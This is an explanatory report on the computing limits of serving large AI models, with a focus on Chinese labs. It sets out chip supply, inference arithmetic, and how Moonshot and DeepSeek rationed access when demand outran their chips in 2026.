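# Compute limits on serving frontier AI models, and China's push for domestic AI chips

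## Training, serving and the chips both need

A developer needs specialised chips to train a large language model and then to run it for users, which engineers call serving or inference. A company can have enough chips to train a model but too few to serve it. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American systems on some tests. Within days the company stopped taking new subscribers because demand had nearly used up its computing capacity, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

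A lab can have enough chips to train one of the world's strongest models but too few to serve it. This is partly because the lab chooses the size of its training run and can spread the work over more weeks if chips are scarce. The serving load depends on how much people use the model, and they want their answers immediately.

### What the two jobs consist of

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters using vast amounts of text until the model predicts text well. The parameters then stay fixed while the model is served to users. In serving, chips pass a user's text through the parameters and produce a reply one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, and labs also bill by the token. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the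 company charged up to $3 for every million tokens the model read and $15 for every million it wrote.

Training and serving a model use much the same arithmetic. Serving takes about two operations per token for each parameter in use, one multiplication and one addition, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Training takes about six, by the usual rule of thumb, because after each prediction the algorithm also works back through the model to calculate how to correct it. Serving has therefore used about as much arithmetic as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training.

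Serving a model can quickly take more arithmetic than training it. Z.ai, another Beijing lab, reports in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that its small model GLM-5.3-Flash had a training corpus of about 30 trillion tokens and handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days of anonymous public testing. At that pace, the arithmetic used for serving would match that of the initial training in about nine days. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the later stages of training and counts repeated text that a server doesn't have to process again. But even if it is off by a factor of five, serving a model this popular would overtake training within two months. Z.ai concludes that when serving costs exceed training costs, it is better to train a smaller model for longer, because the smaller model saves on every token served.

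The final training run also accounts for only a minority of a lab's research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu estimate that the runs behind released models took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The shares at two much smaller Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12 and 23 per cent. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released. The sample is small and the estimates have wide margins, but they suggest that a lab that has finished a model still needs its chips for experiments on the next one.

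Research, training and serving therefore compete for the same hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's split in 2025 was roughly even between research and training on one side and serving on the other. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab whose cheap and capable models unsettled stock markets in early 2025, has described shifting machines between these uses over the day. In its account, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, all the machines in its serving system answered users during the busy daytime hours, and some returned to research and training at night. Training and serving are also less distinct than they were, because much modern training is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and the algorithm rewards its successes. This requires the chips to generate answers, just as they do for customers.

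Chips aren't perfectly interchangeable between training and serving, though. Training speed usually depends on how fast a chip does arithmetic, while generating an answer depends more on how fast it can read its memory. Software also affects how well a chip suits each task. The South China Morning Post reported that the leading Chinese models still relied on advanced American chips for training in 2026, while Z.ai says it serves its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. A Chinese chip that is good enough only for serving can still help with training if it takes over serving work from an Nvidia chip, which can then be used for training.

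### From the factory to the user

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from the chips that draw images in video games. Besides fast arithmetic, AI chips need quick access to the model's parameters, which are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. HBM determines how much data a chip can hold and how fast it can read that data.

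Kimi K3, for example, is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a small part of the model, in this case 104 billion of 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). The next token may need a different part, so the chips have to keep the whole model in memory. The full file is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. One of Nvidia's GB200 chips has about 0.19 terabytes of HBM, so it takes nine of them just to hold the model, before it serves any users. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more closely linked chips.

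Anyone can download that file because K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that Moonshot published the parameters and others can run the model on their own hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. "Open-source" is a stronger term than "open-weight" because it also implies enough code and training information for outsiders to study how the developer made the model. Publishing the weights appeals to a lab short of chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes it as a way to make use of computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. It doesn't increase the total supply of chips, and whoever hosts K3 needs as many chips as Moonshot does, whether nine or 64.

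Several kinds of company help produce these chips. Chip designers draw up the circuits and write the software that programmers use to control them, but usually own no factories. Nvidia, in California, is by far the most important designer. Its Chinese competitors include Huawei, a telecoms and smartphone company that sells AI chips under the name Ascend, and Cambricon, a Beijing specialist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Huawei has recently overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. The comparison is based on rated speeds, which may not match performance in practice, and Huawei's lead is due in large part to a pause in Nvidia's official exports.

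A foundry prints the designers' circuits onto wafers, using some of the most expensive machinery in any industry, and cuts the wafers into chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips. SMIC of Shanghai reportedly makes Huawei's, and Domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race* cites SMIC's limited capacity for advanced chips as a constraint on supply. Designers can't sell their finished processors without HBM, the memory that sits beside them. It comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and the Chinese company CXMT is trying to join them.

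Cloud companies buy the chips in bulk, install them in data centres with the necessary power and cooling, and rent them out. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, all but one of them major cloud providers, own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad.

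The model lab comes last. It employs the researchers, trains the model and sells access by subscription or through an interface that other companies' software can call.

### Why labs without a cloud run short first

China has two kinds of model lab. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, develop models and also run large clouds. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are independent, meaning that no cloud company owns them. Alibaba previewed a new version of its Qwen model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, on the same weekend that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers.

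Their independence has limits. Alibaba and Tencent both back Moonshot, China Daily (2026) reported. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced about 18 per cent of Moonshot's Chinese operating company to government bodies, and found Tencent money in all five of the leading model companies it examined. DeepSeek's founder, however, still holds over 80 per cent of its Chinese company. A model company with a cloud provider as a shareholder still lacks a cloud of its own, and this shows when demand jumps.

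Independent labs mostly rent their computing power. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax used only cloud services for its research computing, and Z.ai, which owns some equipment, appears to have relied mainly on outside suppliers. Z.ai's research costs rose by 45 per cent in 2025, and CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) lists the fees it paid those suppliers among the causes (Zhipu is the company's older name). A lab that suddenly needs more computing power has to find a supplier with spare chips, agree on a price, and make its software work on those chips. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026) reports that Z.ai publicly appealed to chip makers and data-centre owners to become its partners in February 2026, after its new model GLM-5 drew more users than it could handle. Z.ai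 had already adapted the model to chips from three Chinese designers, Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads.

A company that owns a cloud and needs more chips for AI can first reassign some it already has. Google and Meta, for instance, give their AI labs only part of the chips they own and use the rest for other products or, in Google's case, for paying customers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can also move chips between uses, though they have to choose which other work to delay. The research firm Omdia (2025) observed that Nvidia's H800 and H20 chips were hard to find in Chinese cloud services, despite heavy stockpiling in 2024 and early 2025. The owners may have been keeping the chips for their own use, though the scarcity on the rental market could have other causes.

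Renting doesn't fully explain Moonshot's limited compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of their hardware. They rent in a market with many more chips and have much more money to spend. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing services in 2025, according to a Stanford figure that Cheng cites in *Moonshot AI's IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*. Moonshot raised about $3 billion in the first five months of 2026. Its president, Yutong Zhang, had already told the World Economic Forum, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

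It is debatable how much of Moonshot's trouble came from scarcity. Cheng points out that the company had plenty of cash and suspects that it invested too little in computing before the launch. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, made a similar point in AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), saying that Moonshot lacked the chips for the surge but that the main reason was more likely its failure to anticipate it. Both may well be right, and the export controls could still matter, because every lab sometimes misjudges demand and will recover faster if it can rent thousands of good chips at short notice.

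The number of people a Chinese lab can serve thus depends first on demand for tokens. Epoch AI's proxies, which it calls imperfect, suggest that worldwide demand is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to meet it grows 3.4-fold. Chinese models attract a good part of that demand. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pick among many providers, all came from Chinese companies. Such rankings count the tokens that providers delivered, so they give little indication of how many more tokens customers would have used if more had been available. Kimi K3 later dropped out of the top ten, which Cheng says may be due to its price and limited capacity.

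How much demand a lab can meet depends on how many chips it can get and how many tokens each can produce. American rules determine which foreign chips a Chinese company may buy, and increasingly which ones it may rent abroad. Chinese designers and factories have to make up the difference. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, it warned that it could serve only a limited volume until the second half of the year, when Huawei was due to ship large numbers of its Ascend 950PR supernodes, groups of chips linked closely enough to work as one machine. In mid-November users were still running into new limits on free use, which Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* attributed to a shortage of computing power.

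## How to calculate what a cluster of chips can serve

The number of people a group of AI chips can serve depends on how much memory the chips have, how fast they can read it and how fast they can do arithmetic. Simple multiplication and division give an upper limit for each. Real systems often reach only a quarter or a half of these limits, but the calculations still show which resource will run out first.

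### One request from start to finish

When a user pastes in a long document and asks for a summary, the server splits the text into tokens and passes them through the model's layers together. This stage is called prefill. In each layer, the model computes two sets of numbers per token, called keys and values, and uses them to relate each token to the ones before it, a step called attention. The chips store the keys and values in a KV cache because the model uses them again when it processes later tokens. At the end of prefill, the model produces the first token of its answer.

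The model generates the remaining tokens one at a time, in a stage called decode. In each pass, the newest token goes through all the layers, and the chips read the KV cache to relate that token to everything before it. The pass adds the token's keys and values to the cache and produces the next token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes. Decode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The server can then delete the cache or keep it in case the user replies.

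Keeping the cache can save a lot of work. Umans, a small company that hosts open-weight models, gave Kimi K3 a prompt of just over a million tokens on 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips. According to Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the first token took 150.7 seconds to appear. A follow-up in the same session took 1.96 seconds, because the cache already covered all but about 1,900 of the tokens.

### Arithmetic limits prefill, and memory speed limits decode

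At two operations per token for each active parameter, the work in prefill comes to roughly:

*operations = 2 × active parameters × input tokens*

With K3's 104 billion active parameters, a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes about 21 quadrillion operations. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would need about four seconds if together they sustained 5 quadrillion operations a second, roughly a quarter of their rating for 16-bit numbers. The formula leaves out attention, for which the number of operations grows with the square of the prompt's length. Attention adds little for short prompts, but at a million tokens it can take more operations than everything else combined.

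Arithmetic is the bottleneck in prefill because the chip gets so much use out of each parameter it fetches. It reads the parameter from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens. In decode, a single conversation has only one new token at a time. The chip fetches each active parameter, uses it once and fetches the next. Its arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory, and the speed of the memory sets a minimum time for each step:

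*time per step ≥ bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth*

*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) does this calculation for a very small model, OLMo-2-1B, on a gaming card. The model has 1.48 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 2.96 gigabytes, and the card can read 936 gigabytes a second. One pass therefore takes at least 3.2 milliseconds, which allows at most 316 passes a second. The best measured speed was 200 passes a second, or 63 per cent of that limit.

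Larger systems can fall further short of their calculated maximum speed. The layer sizes on Moonshot AI's model card imply that about half of K3's active parameters take up roughly 4 bits each and the rest 16, so generating one token requires reading about 140 gigabytes from memory. Eight GB300 chips, which pair the B300 design with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors, can together read about 64 terabytes a second. Each token therefore takes at least 2.2 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 460 tokens a second. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the project behind the widely used serving program vLLM, reports a measured speed of 111 tokens a second on this hardware.

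Much of the shortfall comes from delays between operations. LMSYS, the group behind the rival program SGLang, went from 44 tokens a second to 113, mainly by merging hundreds of small operations and cutting the time that chips spent waiting for one another (*SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, 2026). Memory bandwidth thus sets a limit that software can raise only by reducing the bytes that chips read per token, but it doesn't predict the speed that users will get.

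Serving one person at a time would waste most of the hardware, so servers process many conversations in each decode step. This is batching. The chips read a parameter once and use it for every conversation in the batch, which spreads the cost of reading the weights over all the users. The output of the whole system is:

*tokens per second = conversations in the batch ÷ time per step*

As long as memory is the bottleneck, an extra conversation adds little to the time per step. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) derives the point at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck for a model's output layer, and the same reasoning applies to any layer in which every token uses every parameter. With 16-bit parameters, the number of operations the chip does per byte it reads equals the number of conversations in the batch. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35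 trillion bytes per second, a ratio of nearly 300. Memory is therefore the bottleneck until the batch reaches about 300 conversations, after which arithmetic is.

This calculation covers only the weights. Each conversation also has its own KV cache, which the chips must read at every step and normally can't share between users. With long conversations, reading the caches can take as long as reading the weights.

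### How much of Kimi K3 fits on a chip

A chip can only work on conversations whose caches fit in memory alongside the model:

*memory needed = weights + (conversations × cache per conversation)*

A mixture-of-experts model needs far less arithmetic than its size suggests, but it still needs memory for all its parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, an older model that has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token, so it needs the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter model and the memory of a 47-billion-parameter one. K3 has 27 times as many parameters as it uses per token. Nearly every layer has 896 small networks, called experts, and K3 selects 16 of them for each token, but all 896 have to be in memory.

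K3's parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes at exactly 4 bits each. The published file is larger, at 1.56 terabytes, because its number format, MXFP4, adds a scaling factor for every 32 parameters, and because Moonshot AI didn't compress attention and some other parts of the model to 4 bits.

Dividing the model's file size by the memory of one chip gives the minimum number of chips that could hold a copy. In practice the number is higher, because most servers come with eight chips and the caches also take up memory. According to vLLM, K3 "can barely fit" on one server with eight B300s, and needs at least 16 chips of the previous generation. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran it on 32 of the older H100s.

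| Chip | Memory per chip | Fewest chips that could hold the weights | Chips used in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a file of the same size and also runs on eight B300s, according to the cloud company Spheron.

Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 740 for conversations once the model is loaded. K3 needs little memory per conversation because only 24 of its 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the conversation, while the other 69 keep a summary of fixed size. LMSYS puts the cache at about 27 kilobytes per token and the summaries at 54 megabytes on each of the eight chips. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, therefore takes 2.7 gigabytes for the cache and 0.4 for the summaries, or 3.1 in total. About 240 such conversations would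 fit.

LMSYS fitted about half as many. Its best arrangement held 12.2 million tokens on eight GB300s, enough for 122 conversations of that length. The software needs working memory of its own, and it reserves space for the fixed-size summaries before it can determine how many it will need.

Software can make a much larger difference than that. In the more usual arrangement, each of the eight chips kept its own full copy of the cache, which left room for only 1.5 million tokens. When LMSYS replayed recorded coding-agent sessions in this arrangement, output collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions because their caches no longer fit. Dividing the cache among the chips let the same hardware handle 48 sessions. The difference was even larger on Umans's 16 B200s, where one arrangement could safely run only two agent sessions at a time and another had room for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens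 each.

### Speed for each user or output for all

Even if 122 conversations fit in memory, they may run too slowly to be useful. Suppose the same eight chips serve 100 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. The batch then has so many tokens that most of the experts are used at every step. If the tokens are spread evenly across the experts, the chips read about 1.3 terabytes of weights and 0.3 terabytes of cache per step, which takes at least 25 milliseconds. Each user gets at most 39 tokens a second, compared with 460 for a single user, but the total rises to about 3,900. The arithmetic for each step would take only about a millisecond, so reading memory is still the bottleneck.

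A mixture-of-experts model needs unusually large batches before this changes. Each of K3's experts works on only one token in 56 on average, so giving each expert 300 tokens would take a batch of nearly 17,000. No eight-chip server has room for that many conversations. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to spread the experts over several servers so that each chip holds a few of them and receives the tokens that need them from the other chips. This is one reason Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips. Spreading the experts out also strains the network between the chips, since every token has to travel to its experts and back in nearly every layer.

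*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) extends these calculations to include the network. Its model combines arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and network delays, then searches through batch sizes and ways of dividing up the work to find the fastest output at each cost per token. The operator has to choose a point on the resulting curve, because larger batches lower the cost per token but slow down each answer.

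The research firm SemiAnalysis has measured such curves for K3. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) and SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* (2026), it varied the number of simultaneous users and recorded the total tokens per second for each chip:

| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Total per B200 | Total per B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6,192 | 7,855 |
| 50 | 3,976 | 6,083 |
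| 100 | 2,384 | 4,051 |
| 200 | 976 | 2,027 |

An operator who promises 200 tokens a second rather than 30 loses about three quarters of a B300's output and more than four fifths of a B200's. The totals look far higher than the ceiling calculated above because they include tokens read as well as tokens written. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, the test replays coding-agent sessions and serves most of each request from the cache.

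Umans ran a much harsher test, with 8,192-token prompts and an empty cache each time. Eight B300s generated a total of 552 tokens a second across 16 simultaneous requests. Both tests are valid, but a figure for tokens per second means little unless the reader knows which tokens it counts and how many came from the cache.

### From arriving requests to chips

A lab sees requests arriving over time, so it still has to work out how many will be in progress at once. A result from queueing theory known as Little's law gives the average:

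*requests in progress = requests arriving per second × seconds each one takes*

Suppose 100 requests arrive every second and each takes 40 seconds, enough to write 1,000 tokens at 25 a second. On average, 4,000 requests are in progress at once. If each has a context of 100,000 tokens and every group of eight chips has room for 120 such requests, the lab needs 34 groups, or 272 chips.

The length of each response matters as much as the number of requests. K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, at maximum effort by default. If the reasoning lengthens a response from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, each request takes 400 seconds and the lab needs about ten times as many chips to serve the same number of users.

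Little's law also explains why an overloaded service can deteriorate quickly. Larger batches slow every request, so each one stays on the chips longer. More requests are then in progress at once, which uses more memory and slows them all further. Once the memory is full, the server has to make new requests wait, or drop caches and compute them again later. If requests keep arriving faster than the chips can finish them, the queue grows until users give up or the operator turns them away.

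A lab therefore has to plan for its busiest hour. Averages can hide a shortage, because capacity that sits idle at four in the morning can't be saved for requests at three in the afternoon. This daily pattern is predictable, but the launch of a popular model is harder to plan for, since demand may jump to several times its usual level within days and the lab can't predict the size of the jump.

### DeepSeek's cluster in February 2025

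DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for its own service in early 2025, so we can try these formulas on real traffic. The figures cover 24 hours at the end of February, when DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. According to a translation in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the models took in 608 billion tokens, 342 billion of them from a cache on disk, and generated 168 billion. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 eight-chip servers, or about 1,800 chips, and a peak of 278 servers, or about 2,200 chips.

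DeepSeek ran prefill and decode on separate servers. Atlas Cloud gives the throughput as 73,700 tokens a second for each prefill server, including tokens from the cache, and 14,800 for each decode server. At those rates, the day's input would keep about 95 servers busy around the clock and the output about 131. The total is 227, almost exactly the reported average. The figures are therefore consistent, though DeepSeek may well have calculated the rates from the totals. The translation gives the rates per H800, but they must be per server, because DeepSeek would have needed only about 28 servers if each chip were that fast.

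The arithmetic formula gives a more independent check. V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so a token takes about 74 billion operations. Excluding cached input, each prefill chip did about 300 trillion operations a second, or 15 per cent of what an H800 can do with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek mostly used. The decode chips reached about 7 per cent, so arithmetic speed clearly did not limit decode. An estimate of DeepSeek's capacity based only on rated arithmetic speed would have been about seven times the actual figure for prefill, and more for decode.

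The formulas fit memory and batching better. DeepSeek generated 168 billion tokens in a day, and each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so about 93,000 answers must have been in progress on average, or 88 per decode chip. The average answer had about 5,000 tokens of context, and each token took up roughly 70 kilobytes of cache. The caches therefore filled about 31 of each chip's 80 gigabytes, which left room for its share of the model. An H800 needs at least 9 milliseconds to read those caches, out of the roughly 48 milliseconds between tokens. The chip spent the rest of that time reading weights, doing arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips.

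Outsiders came close to this performance within months. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100s in which each server processed 52,300 input tokens a second and generated 22,300 output tokens a second. The output rate is higher than DeepSeek's, but the test used uniform prompts of only 2,000 tokens, which leave less cache to read than longer conversations do, while DeepSeek was serving live traffic, which is less regular.

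The same disclosure shows the cost of covering peak demand. DeepSeek calculated its daily cost of $87,072 by pricing the average number of servers in use at $2 per chip-hour. Counting only average use makes sense for a company that can use its spare chips for research at night. A company that rented the peak number of 278 servers around the clock and left some idle would have paid $106,752, or 23 per cent more. DeepSeek was also offering discounts at night, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) noted.

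Newer chips can serve many more tokens, but how many more depends heavily on the speed the operator promises each user. SemiAnalysis measured a peak of 2,965 tokens a second per chip for R1 on the H200, a successor to the H100 with more and faster memory, in *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, and 15,868 on the B300 in *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*. The gap is much smaller when each user gets 50 tokens a second, with 982 tokens a second per chip on the H200 and 1,779 on the B300.

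### How agents change the number of users

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by using software, for example to search files, edit code and run tests. After each action, the program running the agent adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined eight leading models as they fixed real software bugs. These tasks used far more tokens than a conversation about code or a single programming question, and most of the difference came from tokens the models read.

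Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, adds 2,000 at each of its 50 steps, and resends the whole conversation with every request. The first request contains 10,000 tokens and the last 108,000. All 50 requests total nearly 3 million tokens, although the conversation never gets longer than about 110,000. If the agent writes 500 tokens at each step, its total output is only 25,000.

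The model has already processed most of the 3 million tokens, so with a perfect cache the chips would have to process only about 4 per cent of them. Moonshot AI reports in its launch post that its cache covers more than 90 per cent of the input in coding work, and Umans measured 89.7 per cent on replayed agent sessions.

DeepSeek's 2025 figures imply that a chatbot exchange with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would occupy one of its servers for about 0.07 seconds, at its cache rate of 56 per cent. The agent task above would take about 11 seconds at a cache rate of 90 per cent, as long as 150 exchanges. DeepSeek's average of 227 servers could thus have served 26 million people who each had ten exchanges a day, but only about 180,000 who each gave an agent ten tasks a day. Without any cache, one task would take as long as about 1,250 exchanges, and the service could have handled only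 about 20,000 such agent users.

These figures probably understate how many chips agents need. DeepSeek's decode speed was for conversations of about 5,000 tokens, and agents have longer ones, so the chips must read more cache at every step. The token counts are also invented for the example. Real tasks vary widely, so a lab can't predict its load just by counting subscribers. A few thousand programmers who run agents all day may need more chips than a million people who ask occasional questions.

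Agents also occupy memory for longer. If one chat starts on K3 every second, and each has 5,000 tokens of context and lasts 40 seconds, Little's law gives 40 chats in progress at once, and their caches take up about 23 gigabytes in total. If one agent session starts every second, and each has 100,000 tokens of context and lasts half an hour, 1,800 are in progress at once and their caches take up 5.6 terabytes, more than three times the size of the model. An agent spends much of its session waiting for a test or a search to finish, so operators often move its cache to the server's cheaper ordinary memory until the next request arrives.

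## What labs do when demand exceeds capacity

When requests arrive faster than a lab's chips can process them, the lab has to decide which users to refuse, slow down or restrict. Moonshot AI had to make that decision in July and October 2026, and DeepSeek had to in November.

### July: Moonshot stops taking new subscribers

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Three days later, it announced that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecast and were close to the limit of its cluster. It immediately stopped selling new consumer subscriptions and reserved its computing power for people who had already paid. *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026) reprints the whole statement, which includes an apology to the people Moonshot had turned away.

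The pause applied only to consumers. Moonshot kept selling K3 to developers through its API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software use the model. It charged them 20 yuan for every million tokens the model read, or 2 yuan if the tokens were already in the cache, and 100 yuan for every million it wrote. Developers therefore pay roughly in proportion to their use, while subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for any amount of use up to their plan's limit. That may be why Moonshot closed subscriptions and left the API open, although it didn't give this reason.

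Moonshot also announced that future subscribers would have to buy its coding service separately from the website, the app and its office assistant, so that it could match computing power to each more precisely. Coding agents can use a hundred times as many tokens as chats, which makes the load from a combined plan hard to predict. The announcement confused existing customers, and the company apologised a day later in Kimi's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026). It said that it had not removed the old plans and that existing customers' benefits were unchanged.

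Moonshot's president said that annualised revenue rose more on 17 July than on any earlier day. Two days later, the company stopped accepting new subscribers. It promised to reopen in batches as more chips arrived but set no timetable, according to Subscription Insider's *Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions to Protect Existing Members* (2026). The app was still overloaded about a week later, when a reviewer who had prepared a comparison with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini described being shut out in TechRadar's *I tried to test China’s newest ChatGPT rival but couldn’t get in*, published on 27 July. Subscriptions were evidently on sale again by late October, when people were buying them to try Moonshot's next model.

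### October: cheaper tokens and tighter quotas

That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 24 October. Moonshot cut the API price by about a third, from 20 to 13 yuan per million tokens read and from 100 to 68 yuan per million written. Subscribers soon complained that they were getting less for their money. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, describes customers on the 199-yuan monthly plan who nearly reached their limit after a few complex tasks.

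One developer tried to measure the change with two 699-yuan subscriptions, one on the old terms and one on the new. The developer sent 49 requests, converted the results to the same mix of tokens, and worked out what each subscription's quota would have cost at API prices. The old quota was worth about 1.94 times as much as the new one, so the quota had roughly halved.

Huxiu warns that this result may not hold for all users. It comes from one person's requests, and a different mix of cached input, new input and output could give a different ratio. The developer also ran the test within about a day of the launch, when the service had a fault that used up quotas unnecessarily.

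On 26 October, Moonshot apologised for throttling subscribers and wasting their quotas, and admitted that it should have fixed the fault sooner, according to ifeng's *Kimi就K3.1 Pro限流致歉* (2026). Every subscriber got back 25 per cent of the monthly allowance, about a week's use. Moonshot also changed the model's settings to reduce overlong output and unnecessary sub-agents (extra copies of the model that work on parts of a task), which had wasted its own computing power as well as subscribers' quotas.

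A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per task. In the 50-step agent task from the previous section, the model reads nearly 3 million tokens and writes 25,000. With 90 per cent of the input cached, the task would cost about 14 yuan at K3's API prices. If all prices fell by a third, it would cost about 9 yuan. But if the new model also started more sub-agents and used twice as many tokens, the cost would rise to about 18 yuan. At 14 yuan per task, someone who ran ten such tasks a day would use 199 yuan's worth of tokens in a day and a half.

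Moonshot may have reduced quotas because it couldn't serve the old ones or because it was losing money on them, so the complaints don't show how short of chips it was. The throttling is better evidence of a shortage, since it restricted people who still had quota left.

### November: DeepSeek caps free use

From 15 November, users of DeepSeek's free app and website encountered new limits, which DeepSeek attributed in on-screen notices to "insufficient computing power". Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) quotes one notice saying that users could no longer continue long conversations after 72 hours of inactivity, and another saying that DeepSeek could read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. Yicai Global reported a notice that allowed seven days of inactivity, though some users were blocked after three. DeepSeek also capped each message at about 40,000 characters and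 introduced a daily quota, which some users reached in under two hours.

These limits reduce some of the most resource-intensive work. DeepSeek no longer has to store or rebuild the caches of conversations that have been idle for days, or run prefill on an entire long file. Someone who asks a few short questions a day may never notice the change. It is more likely to affect the users Yicai Global mentions, who revise academic papers with DeepSeek or continue a role-play for weeks.

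DeepSeek's status page had already recorded eight incidents affecting the chat service or the API since the start of October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). Software faults can also cause such incidents, so the incidents are weaker evidence of a chip shortage than the notices.

DeepSeek had no paid plan for consumers, so it could not ask heavy users to pay more. Some offered to pay, and a developer found code on the website for managing quotas, along with a reference to a "coding plan". The API was also extremely busy. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model processed 59.2 trillion tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter in the week to 15 November, more than any other model. That is about 8.5 trillion tokens a day, or 11 times what DeepSeek's whole service handled daily in February 2025. However, OpenRouter may have sent some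 of this traffic to other companies that host the model.

An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may have to choose between training, its paid API and free chat. Free chat brings in no revenue, so it is the cheapest of the three to cut.

### Who bears the cost

Labs can reduce the load on their chips in several ways, which affect different users:

| Measure | How it saves computing power | Who bears most of the cost |
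|---|---|---|
| Closing sign-ups | Stops the number of subscribers from growing | People who want to join, and the lab, which loses their fees |
| Quotas | Limit how many tokens each person can use | Heavy users, especially those who run agents |
| Shorter inputs and conversations | Reduce prefill and cache storage | People with long documents or projects |
| Higher prices, or higher prices at busy hours | Discourage some use and move some of it to quieter hours | People who can't afford to pay more or can't wait |
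| Slower service | Larger batches produce more tokens per chip | Everyone, but especially people waiting for long answers |
| Weaker models or less reasoning | Take less work per token or use fewer tokens | People with hard problems, who may not know why the answers got worse |

Closing sign-ups works quickly and leaves existing customers with the service they paid for. But it does little to reduce the load from those customers, who may use the new model more as they learn what it can do. Quotas reduce that load directly but are harder to justify to people who subscribed on better terms, as Moonshot found in October.

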